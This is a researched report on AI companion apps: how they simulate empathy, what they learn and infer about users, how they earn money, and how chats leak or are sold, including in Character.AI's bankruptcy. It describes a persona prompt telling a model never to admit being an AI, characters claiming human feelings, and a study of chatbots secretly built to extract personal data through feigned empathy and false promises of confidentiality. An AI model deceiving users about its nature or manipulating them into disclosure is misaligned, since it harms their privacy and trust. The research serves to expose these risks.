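# Privacy, manipulation and cultural competence in AI companions

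## What is an AI companion, and how does it simulate emotional understanding?

An AI companion is an AI system that people use, or that a company offers, as a friend, partner or confidant, in a relationship that continues across conversations. Most are chatbots on a phone or website. Some speak, some have an animated face, and a few are physical devices that sit on a table or in a lap. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) traces AI companions back to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which turned users' own sentences into questions and led some users to think it understood them.

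Some definitions of an AI companion depend on what the system was designed for, and others on how people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, describes companion applications as systems designed to form ongoing personal relationships with users. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), a scan of 110 platforms, also includes general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because people become attached to those too. The wider definition makes companions much harder to count, but it suits questions of privacy and manipulation better, since someone who confides in ChatGPT every night can reveal as much as someone who confides in a dedicated app.

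Among the dedicated apps, Replika and Nomi centre on a single companion that the user designs. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) recorded and annotated every screen of five popular companion apps. It describes Replika's character as an animated figure in a customisable room, with a diary that suggests the character has a life while the app is closed. Nomi has users describe their companion in free text, and offers subscribers extra companions. Character.AI and Talkie are closer to libraries, where users publish characters and talk to other people's. Users can create a character by writing a description, without any code. Qian and colleagues found that half of the ten most popular characters on Character.AI in April 2025 came from anime and games.

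Wellbeing apps such as Flourish mostly offer coaching, delivered by a friendly character. Some companions for older people are physical devices. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop machine with a screen and a moving, light-up head. Hyodol, a South Korean talking doll shaped like a small child, also gives reminders about medicine.

General assistants can become companions without being designed for it. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began by using chatbots to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Anthropic's Claude had exchanged declarations of love. She told Tait that she had not set out to find a companion and that "it just kind of happened."

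### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a user tells her AI companion that a job interview went badly. Published research systems show how a companion can get from that message to a reply, though commercial apps may differ in the details.

When a user speaks, software first turns the speech into text. *Mikasa* (Ueno, 2026) describes a Japanese research companion that does this on the phone and sends only the transcript to the server. This protects the recording but discards the user's tone of voice. Other designs keep the audio and estimate emotion from pitch and pace.

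The system may then estimate her mood. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, a paper from the companion firm ZifaCorp, use three numbers between −1 and 1: valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how agitated she is) and dominance (how much in control she seems). A new reading does not simply replace the old one. The software predicts her mood from earlier turns and then corrects the prediction by part of the error:

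new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

The software gives a new reading of the user's mood more weight when it is more confident in that reading, and more still when the user says outright that her mood has changed. If she says she feels better, that can outweigh an hour of gloomy readings.

The language model then receives a block of text called the prompt. The model stores nothing about her between calls, so whatever makes the reply personal has to be in the prompt. Part of the prompt is the persona, a written description of the character the companion plays. Ueno's persona is a stage actor in their mid-forties, whose age, job and values stay fixed whatever the user types. *AUGUSTUS* (2025), a paper on an assistant that remembers its user, includes a persona instruction that the model must never say it is an AI and must pass as a real person.

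The prompt also contains memory, meaning stored facts and summaries about the user. There is usually too much of it to include, so the software ranks the entries. Fang and colleagues score each one like this:

score = 0.35 × similarity to the current message + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

An entry's strength depends on its age, how often the system has retrieved it, and its importance and emotional tags. A note that she lost her last job in March and cried about it would probably rank high tonight.

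The model then generates the reply one word fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of everything before it. If the context contains a warm persona, a sad message and a note about March, the model is likely to produce a tender sentence that mentions March. This is simulated empathy, meaning output that reads as if the model understands or shares the user's feelings, whether or not it does. Voice can add to the effect. Ueno's system first generates and speaks an opening of fewer than ten characters, like the small acknowledgements a listener makes, while it prepares the rest of the reply. The opening is meant to hide the delay, but it also makes the system sound attentive.

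After the conversation, the system stores what was new. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes software that saves the raw exchange during the conversation and does the heavier processing once the user has gone. It then extracts lasting memories and a personality profile, and merges them with the existing ones. Fang and colleagues' software moves a session summary to long-term memory if its importance reaches 0.5 or if the session had an emotional peak. The interview may well qualify as an emotional peak even if nothing else that evening qualifies. By design, this rule fills the memory with the moments people felt most strongly about.

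A few days later, she may get an unprompted message about how the search is going. The instructions in *AUGUSTUS* describe a program that runs the model at regular intervals, as well as when the user logs in or writes, so the model can start a conversation. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) treats such contact as what separates companionship from mere response. According to the paper, it is also the feature most prone to overstepping, and it becomes a nuisance unless users can set its frequency, topics and quiet hours.

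Fang and colleagues' evidence suggests that, of these parts, memory does most to create the impression of understanding. They ran four language models with organised memories and with the complete raw transcript instead. Organised memories raised the average score for emotional intelligence by 0.42 from 3.70 on a five-point scale, about 11%. Once memory was in place, adding a module that simulated a mood for the companion made no measurable difference.

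The evidence for the gain is weaker than it looks, because another language model did the scoring, each of the four models answered only 52 test items on this measure, and every author worked or interned at the firm. The null result is easier to believe because it counts against the firm's own earlier design. The memory also doesn't seem to need a special method, since Mem0, an existing memory system, did about as well on a test of following users' preferences.

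### Why caring words are weak evidence of feeling

When a friend says she missed you, her words are evidence that she did, because people mostly say this when it is true. An AI companion's affectionate words aren't evidence of feeling in the same way, because a persona that specifies affection produces them as readily at the first message as at the thousandth. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that the app Nika AI counts exchanges and, once a conversation passes fifty, generates a journal entry in which the companion describes its feelings about the conversation.

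The mood that Fang and colleagues tried giving their companion is an even plainer case. It was again three numbers, which the user's remarks pushed about and which drifted back to a resting value, like a weight on a spring with friction:

m·e″ = Σf − k(e − e₀) − c·e′

Here e is the mood, e₀ is the resting mood for the character's personality, f is the pushes on the mood, k is the pull back toward e₀, c is friction and m is inertia. The software converted the result into an emotion label and put the label in the prompt, so any mention of hurt in the reply came from a word for hurt in the prompt.

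In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the error of perceiving a mind in language because it resembles what minds produce, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. It is one form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or a life history to a machine. Until recently this habit rarely misled anyone, since only people could keep up a long, varied and apt conversation. Freire and colleagues warn that it may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. A machine's sentences prove very little about whether it has feelings, though this leaves open whether a machine could feel anything.

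Software can be fairly accurate about what someone feels without sharing the feeling, and that accuracy is enough for a company to act on the information. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist at the University of Texas whom Tait interviewed, holds that the sense of feeling seen happens entirely on the human side, and that models reflect information back without any real psychological inference. The first claim seems right, but the second is too strong for a system that keeps a running estimate of its user's mood and a profile of her personality.

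### How companion apps earn money

Companion apps earn from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, often in combination. Each rewards long use, but not in quite the same way.

Qian and colleagues found that some platforms reserve explicit content and unlimited messages for subscribers. A flat subscription fee earns the provider more the longer users stay subscribed, however much they write. The provider pays for the computing time behind every reply, so subscribers who seldom write are the cheapest to serve. But people who seldom write also tend to cancel, so the provider needs users to feel attached enough to renew.

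In-app purchases link revenue to time more directly, because each further session is another chance to sell virtual currency or an extra feature. The app Linky made $700,000 this way in one month, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by Indicator, a publication on digital deception. Advertisers pay per view. In HiWaifu, an app built around anime characters, Rauh and colleagues saw a full-screen video advertisement every time they opened a chat. Some platforms also pay the creators of popular characters based on measures such as how many messages the characters attract, so these amateur authors, like the company, benefit from long conversations.

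Revenue from AI companion apps is still modest. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that the apps brought in $82 million on mobile in the first half of 2025 and would bring in more than $120 million over the full year (Appetizer Mobile, 2025). The full-year figure averages roughly $350,000 for each of the 337 apps counted. A few large apps presumably take most of the revenue, leaving many small firms to handle intimate conversations on very little income.

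### How many people use them

Rauh and colleagues report 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, including 128 that had appeared that year. Indicator has since put the number in app stores at almost 500, but this is probably a looser count, since the 337 were all earning revenue. DatingNews, again citing Sensor Tower data, reports that Americans' time on companion apps rose from about 580 million hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 705 million in the 2026 figures. Time on dating and social discovery apps fell from 330 million hours to 280 million.

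Usage figures for individual products need careful interpretation. Replika has had 30.7 million downloads but has only about 542,000 monthly users, fewer than one for every fifty downloads, according to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). Character.AI has 21 million accounts, which are now part of a bankruptcy sale, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

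General assistants may or may not account for far more companion-like use than dedicated companion apps. ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Qian and colleagues estimate that between 3.4% and 39.8% of the use of such assistants is companion-like. The low figure counts companionship, role-play and emotional conversation, while the high figure comes from different data and also includes small talk. The width of this range suggests that nobody outside the companies knows the true share.

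Surveys of young people agree more closely. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 404 Media, November 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles with AI friends. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, though Gallup cautions that its data cannot show which came first. The Christian youth organisation Young Life surveyed young people in 11 countries and also found that over a third had an AI companion (*Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, Crossmap News, 2026). In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers cited by Rauh and colleagues, 72% had tried a companion at least once,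 but 33% used one for social purposes.

Estimates of how many American adults use AI for emotional or social purposes depend heavily on the question asked. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 10% of adults use AI for emotional support or advice and 4% for company. Elon's category is broad and includes advice on important life issues. Only a third of its 27%, or about 9% of adults online, regard the AI as a friend, which is much closer to Pew's figures.

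AI companions may ease some users' loneliness, but the same design raises concerns about privacy, manipulation and cultural competence. A companion remembers users by storing intimate data, some volunteered and some inferred by software, which other people may later obtain. A company that profits from users' attachment, and whose software can estimate when they feel low, can manipulate their feelings to keep them talking or paying against their own interests. Cultures also differ in which feelings people should show, how strongly and to whom, so a reply that comforts one user may strike another as intrusive or cold.

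## What do companion apps learn about their users?

A companion app learns about its users from what they enter at sign-up, what they write, say and upload afterwards, and their phones' records of when they open the app. Software can then infer facts that users never stated.

### What the apps collect

Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, found 489 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that advertise AI companionship. In December 2025, one of the researchers used 30 of these apps on real phones, from signing up to trying to delete the account. The sample included the ten most reviewed apps, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten chosen at random from the remaining 90%.

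Of the 30 apps, 23 asked new users for more than a name and age. Seven asked about sexual and romantic interests. BALA AI's options included "forbidden love" and "domination", and Emochi's included "Cousin" and "Boss". Seven asked which gender the user wanted to talk to, which is a fairly good indicator of sexual orientation. Linky rewarded users with its own currency for uploading photos and giving their height, weight and occupation.

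Companion apps learn far more from conversations than from sign-up forms. Brigham and colleagues found privacy policies for 27 of the apps, and in 19 of them the provider says it collects what users write to their companions. The other policies are often too broad to tell whether the provider collects these messages. EVA AI sends photos that users share in chat to an outside service that identifies the objects in them. Replika, Character.AI, Kindroid and Tolan also offer voice or video calls, which could let a provider capture tone of voice as well as words.

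The most common type of data that apps on Apple's store reported collecting was "product interaction", which covers app launches, taps and scrolling on the phone. Eighteen of the apps reported it. A log of launches shows when someone is awake at four in the morning. Nine apps reported sharing a device identifier for tracking, which lets an advertiser link a person's use of a companion app to their activity elsewhere. These reports probably understate what the apps hold, because only one of the apps that asked about sexual orientation or interests reported collecting "sensitive info", Apple's category for such facts.

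The software also writes its own notes about users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved, taken from chat histories donated by 80 users. Of these memories, 28% contained personal data as defined by EU data protection law, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. About half recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. OpenAI's documentation indicates that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 35% of participants had health information in memory. The percentages are rough because another language model labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

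In February 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed eleven romantic chatbots in *Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* and gave every one its privacy warning label. Two years later the policies were still vague. Brigham and colleagues found nine providers that explicitly reserve the right to train AI models on users' content, and 14 that use looser wording such as "improving our services". Only Grok's policies offered a way to refuse training and keep using the app. Rauh and colleagues likewise found few guarantees in the terms of the five apps they audited. The main change since Mozilla's review is that general assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, have also gained memory, so the same privacy concerns now apply to many people who would never download a romantic chatbot.

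Eleven of the apps' policies contain a warning against putting personal information in chats, at least without consent to its processing. Tolan forbids users to submit anything that "contains personal data", but it also describes its companions as "friends", and users could hardly follow that rule and have much of a friendship.

### Why people tell a companion so much

Part of the explanation is that some users, such as those quoted in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), feel safer with a companion than with friends, because it has no link to their social circle and so cannot gossip about them or fall out with them. This reasoning is sound about friends, but it overlooks the company, which receives a written record of what the user confides. Some users also assume that their chats have the same protection as a conversation with a therapist, according to research reviewed in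 *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026).

A companion also appears to confide in its user. People often answer one confidence with another, and a persona can produce an endless supply of made-up ones. In *The Ticker Tape* in November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked characters on five platforms whether they were human. A Nomi character said it had "thoughts, feelings, and emotions just like everyone else". A Kindroid character that was apparently a time traveller said it was born human and bleeds.

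Four of the eight replies that Phillips quotes included a question back to her, such as "Why do you ask?" Eight replies are too few to show how common this is, but ignoring such a question feels rude, and answering it adds another fact to the record. In *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, Chesterman (2026) argues that companies also have chatbots call themselves "I" to keep people sharing. Companies' motives are hard to establish, but there is better evidence for the effect on users. Several of the experiments that Wang and colleagues review found that human-like cues and empathetic replies increase disclosure, even among people who care about privacy.

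Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much a chatbot could obtain if someone built it for that purpose. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three open language models with four sets of hidden instructions:

- The benign chatbot simply talked.
- The direct chatbot asked for personal information at every turn.
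- The user-benefit chatbot did what the user wanted before asking.
- The reciprocal chatbot also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, validated the user's feelings and promised confidentiality.

Participants could talk about anything. They learned the study's full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using a list of 103 categories.

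All three probing designs obtained significantly more personal information than the benign one. Over 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed something. Other participants received a form that asked for personal details in exchange for a more personalised chat, and only 24% of them disclosed anything. People could see what the form requested and decline, whereas a chatbot can request the same details one question at a time, during a conversation the user is enjoying.

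The direct and user-benefit chatbots both collected more data than the reciprocal one, although the paper's abstract describes the social strategy as the most effective. The reciprocal chatbot's advantage was that people did not mind it. They trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and found its questions about as relevant. They also lied to it less than to the direct and user-benefit chatbots. The researchers checked some participants' answers against records from the recruitment site and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Only four involved the reciprocal chatbot, while 33 involved the direct or user-benefit ones, so some of the data those two collected was useless.

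The reciprocal result matters most for companions, because a chatbot that pesters people may do well in a single session, but a companion app depends on users returning for months. The experiment is a limited guide to companions, since participants had one short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot and mostly disclosed their age, hobbies and country. It also does not show what any provider intends. But the reciprocal instructions closely resemble an ordinary companion persona with a request to gather data added.

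### What users never said

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from inference. Memory holds what a user stated, while inference combines those facts with general knowledge to reach conclusions the user did not state (inferred data).

Inferring a user's attributes takes very little engineering. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt, about a page long, that tells a language model to list as many lasting attributes of the user as possible and give each a confidence score. Explicit statements score 0.9 or more, clear implications 0.6 to 0.89, and weak ones 0.3 to 0.59. Guesses that are "very speculative but plausible" still go on the list, with a score as low as 0.1.

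Suppose a user sends her companion three messages in one week. On Monday she complains that the tram stop outside the children's ward has closed, so she has to walk home after her night shifts. On Wednesday she asks for a snack to keep in her locker, because she was 3.4 at four in the morning and the vending machine was empty. On Friday she asks for a recipe for one, since Dan is still at his brother's.

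She has not mentioned an illness, an employer or any trouble at home. But 3.4 could be a blood sugar reading in the units that British and Australian patients use. It is low enough to need sugar straight away, so she probably has diabetes and takes insulin. Night shifts, a locker and a children's ward suggest a hospital job, and the lost tram stop narrows down which hospital it is, since very few can have lost one that week. "Still" and the recipe for one suggest that Dan is a partner who has moved out, though he might be a flatmate or a son. On the prompt's scale, the hospital job might score 0.85, the diabetes 0.8 and the separation 0.5.

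The times of her messages would also support the guess that she works night shifts if she goes quiet at eight each morning and starts writing again in mid-afternoon. A filter that searched the messages for names, diagnoses and addresses would find only Dan's name.

### How accurate are the inferences?

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues carried out the first large test of whether general-purpose language models can infer personal attributes from text. They gave GPT-4 the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight attributes. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, with accuracy ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. In the paper's illustration, GPT-4 works out that a commuter lives in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre particularly associated with that city.

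The 85.5% figure is how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers, who inferred the answers from the comments and kept only those they felt fairly sure about. GPT-4 would do worse on a random person who gave little away. The more alarming result is that it did the work about 240 times faster than the human readers and at a hundredth of the cost. Removing identifying details gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool had deleted the place names and addresses it could find, GPT-4 still identified the location about 55% of the time.

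Later studies use chatbot conversations, which are closer to what a companion provider holds. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. More than a third of the messages contained personal information. The researchers removed the messages in which software had detected users explicitly describing themselves, then asked a language model to infer the three attributes from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The country score may be inflated, because the use of Portuguese presumably identified many of the Brazilians.

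The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to take technical topics as a sign that a user was male, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and modern interests as a sign that they were young. It misidentified half of the women as men and assigned about half of the Pakistanis the wrong nationality, often American or British. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Inferred data can therefore harm people by exposing those who fit the stereotypes and misdescribing those who do not. People who are misdescribed may never learn why an app treats them as a different age, gender or nationality.

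Wang and colleagues studied chats about mental health, the kind of conversation that matters most for companions. One language model played each of 240 people profiled in an American health survey, with instructions to treat personal details as private, and a second played a supportive chatbot. A model that saw only the transcript then tried to infer 21 attributes of the user. It found enough evidence to guess about nine of them, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. On average, it correctly inferred about seven facts from a chat in which the user wrote roughly twelve messages. Simulated users in serious distress were no more exposed than those who were coping.

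The simulated users in those conversations revealed about as many attributes as clients in real counselling transcripts, but different ones. They revealed the severity of their depression in 86% of chats, compared with 27% of real sessions, and their sex in only 25% of chats, compared with 86% of real sessions. The study therefore probably overstates how much a single chat exposes about mental health and understates how much it exposes about basic facts such as age and sex.

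Models have also become better at identifying who a user is, not just details such as her job or her diabetes, though so far only for some people. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The method depends on the model having seen the person's writing in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar.

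The tests used comments, reviews and stories, and chats with a companion may be harder to attribute. If the result holds for chats too, a pseudonym would still protect someone who has never published anything online. It would give much less protection to someone who has posted a lot, and deleting the old posts would not help, because existing models have already learned from them.

### When does an inference violate privacy?

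The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information flows appropriately when the flow matches the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Those norms depend on what the information is, whom it concerns, who passes it to whom, and on what terms. This theory fits companion apps better than the common approach of sorting facts into private and public, because the user typed every word herself and wanted a reply that took it into account. The hospital worker's doctor should know about her low blood sugar, and she may be happy for her companion to know. But if her employer learned about it from the app, that would break the terms on which she mentioned it.

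Monteiro and colleagues' study suggests that users do think this way. They built a tool that drew inferences from people's ChatGPT histories, and had 18 regular users rate 215 of them. Most participants were more curious than upset, and they judged about three-quarters of the inferences accurate. Their comfort with the same inference varied with who would use it and why. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for ChatGPT's provider using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

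Even within ChatGPT, 12 of the 18 participants objected to inferences from outside their main use of the product. One participant, who used it for work, saw no need for it to remember her family. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Eighteen volunteers, most of them daily users, are too few to give precise numbers, but the gap between the provider and everyone else was the largest effect the researchers found in these ratings.

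Data protection rules have mostly covered what a company collects, whether the user consented and how long the company keeps the data. Chesterman wants the law to consider also whether the company drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to shape the user's behaviour, an approach he calls "inference protection". The case for it is strong, because collection rules are weakest where companions reveal the most about their users. The hospital worker could consent to the storage of all three messages without realising that together they describe her health and her marriage.

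A ban on sensitive inferences would go too far. A companion that could not infer low blood sugar from "3.4" would give her worse advice about snacks, and one that could not recognise sadness would be a poor companion. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since an inference may affect one reply and leave no separate record. Chesterman's questions about need and use are more practical. Under that approach, the software could use the inference about diabetes to answer her question, but keeping it in a profile or using it to choose what to sell her would require a reason.

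### Do users want to be remembered?

Providers can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that a companion can hardly do its job without memory. Replika's policy describes the aim as letting the companion "learn from your interactions". Users often value the result. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study generally found accurate inferences more useful than inaccurate ones, and one participant compared seeing the inferences to reading a journal.

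But users who like a companion to have a memory have not necessarily approved each thing it remembers. Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the ChatGPT memories in their sample. The true share may be a little higher, since the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and would have missed other phrasings. Users may still have welcomed the other memories, because part of a companion's appeal is that it remembers things without being told to. But people can hardly object to a memory they do not know about. Participants in a study by Monteiro and colleagues said that even among the inferences they judged accurate, about one in seven were not useful for the system to know.

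The reply also justifies only part of what providers do with the data. A user can want her companion to keep a note about Dan so that it can ask after him next week, without wanting the app to share her device identifiers for tracking, as nine apps do, or to ask for her location to train its algorithms, as PolyBuzz does.

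## Who can get hold of the conversations later?

The hospital worker mentioned Dan so that her companion could take him into account when replying, but the provider can keep her message long afterwards. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), and its users talk to characters for weeks or months. A provider can use such records to train a later model or guide advertising, and reviewers can read them. The records can also leak, be used in court, or pass to a new owner along with the company.

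### Training: the case of Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, ran an app named Science of Love. Users uploaded conversations with their partners from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and the app estimated how much affection the other person felt. In December 2020 Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. About 750,000 people tried it in under three weeks.

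Scatter Lab had built Luda from about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages, which some 600,000 people had uploaded to Science of Love and an older app. Luda picked the best-fitting reply from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, whereas current companions compose their own. So someone who got an affectionate reply was often reading what a real woman had once written to somebody else. Users noticed what looked like real names and addresses in some replies.

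Luda also sent messages expressing disgust at lesbians and contempt for disabled people. Some users tried to provoke it with leading questions, which influenced the sentences the software picked. But the replies came from stored messages, so the prejudice probably did too. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021.

That April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $93,000. The company had told users that it might use their data to develop new services. The Commission decided that people who signed up for relationship advice could not have foreseen from that phrase that their data would be used to build a chatbot. It also penalised the company for collecting data from children under 14 without parental consent, and for posting some of the conversations on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

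The penalty, roughly 15 cents for each person who had uploaded messages, was far less than the €5 million that Italy's regulator later demanded from Replika's maker. The other people in those conversations had not consented.

Models that generate their replies are less likely to repeat a private message word for word, but the consent users give is still vague. Brigham and colleagues found the wording "improving our services" in many companion apps' policies, and it is no more specific than the phrase that the Korean regulator rejected.

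According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), Character.AI acknowledges in its published training disclosure that it trains models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. Kentucky's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

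### Advertising

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use what people say to its AI, in text or by voice, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see advertisements for boots. The policy matters for companions because Meta lets users create AI characters and talk to them. Users could opt out only by not using Meta's AI, though at launch the policy did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

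Meta promised not to use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects for advertising. The promise is useful, but the protection it gives depends on how the software sorts conversations. A request for a snack to keep in a locker looks like a conversation about food, even if the company could infer from it that the user has diabetes.

Advertisers can benefit from users' chats without seeing them. They can describe the customers they want, and the platform can use the chats to find matching users. A company can therefore truthfully promise never to sell users' conversations while still earning money from what they contain.

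The clearest evidence for dedicated companion apps is that some share device identifiers for tracking. Chats could also be passed on if a company is sold. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that after Character.AI's owner went bankrupt in October 2026, the first bid for the business covered both the chats and the company's accounts with advertising networks. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the bankruptcy court in a letter that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, though no advertiser is known to have done so.

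### Reviewers, leaks and courts

Companies also pay people to read conversations, usually to rate the replies or look for abuse. In August 2025, contractors who rated chats with Meta's AI told Business Insider that they had seen names, phone numbers and photos, and that some users treated the AI as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

Some of this reading protects users, since a reviewer may spot a child in danger, but monitoring also creates new records. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, and the planned sale included those scores, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). A later owner could use a score meant to protect someone who mentioned suicide to identify that person and find those chats.

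Security failures can expose far more people at once. In October 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that a Hong Kong developer had left a server for two of its companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, open to anyone who had the address. The server held more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 users. It also held IP addresses and device identifiers, though no names or email addresses. Someone could match those records against other leaked data to try to identify users.

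In September 2024, a hacker broke into Muah.AI, a site offering sexual AI companions, and obtained 1.9 million email addresses, along with prompts users had written. That leak contained less conversation but was more dangerous for the people in it, because an email address often includes its owner's name.

Children's conversations have also been exposed. In January 2026, Wired reported that two researchers had opened more than 50,000 transcripts of children talking to Bondu, a soft toy with a chatbot inside, by logging in with an ordinary Google account. Bondu's maker closed the gap after the researchers reported it. This failure, like the one at Chattee Chat, took little skill to exploit. Many companion apps come from small firms with little revenue, so more such mistakes seem likely.

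Police and courts can also obtain chats. In the United States, a conversation with a companion lacks the legal privilege that protects a session with a therapist. The best-known companion case is from Britain, where Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Prosecutors later presented messages between him and Sarai, his Replika companion. The two had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual.

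In a lawsuit, a court can also order a company to keep or hand over the chats of people who have nothing to do with the case. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, including those users had erased. OpenAI no longer had to keep new ones after that September. The court later ordered it to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Staab and colleagues' experiment showed that removing such details protects people only partly.

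### How Character.AI's chats came up for sale

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

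Character.ai had already looked for a buyer. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the poor response, which the company's banker blamed on lawsuits and regulation. Disney then offered $20 million to license some of the technology, but not users' data or chats. The app, the brand and the accounts still had no buyer.

On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a notice with nine conditions for any buyer. The conditions included effective age checks, no characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the attorneys general also wanted an opt-out from targeted advertising to cover a user's whole account, not just one device. In the notice,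 they quoted a therapist character that had told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

The next dispute was over a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on how a sale would affect customers' privacy. American law requires one before a bankrupt company can sell personal information in breach of its own privacy policy. A company can avoid the requirement if its policy allows the sale, so the policy's wording mattered a good deal.

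Character.AI told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also permitted a transfer if someone bought the company. On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. The Trustee also pointed out that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The Trustee wanted to know what the company had told users about a sale in earlier versions.

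On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that the court would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). But the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*, Oregon Department of Justice), and the Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

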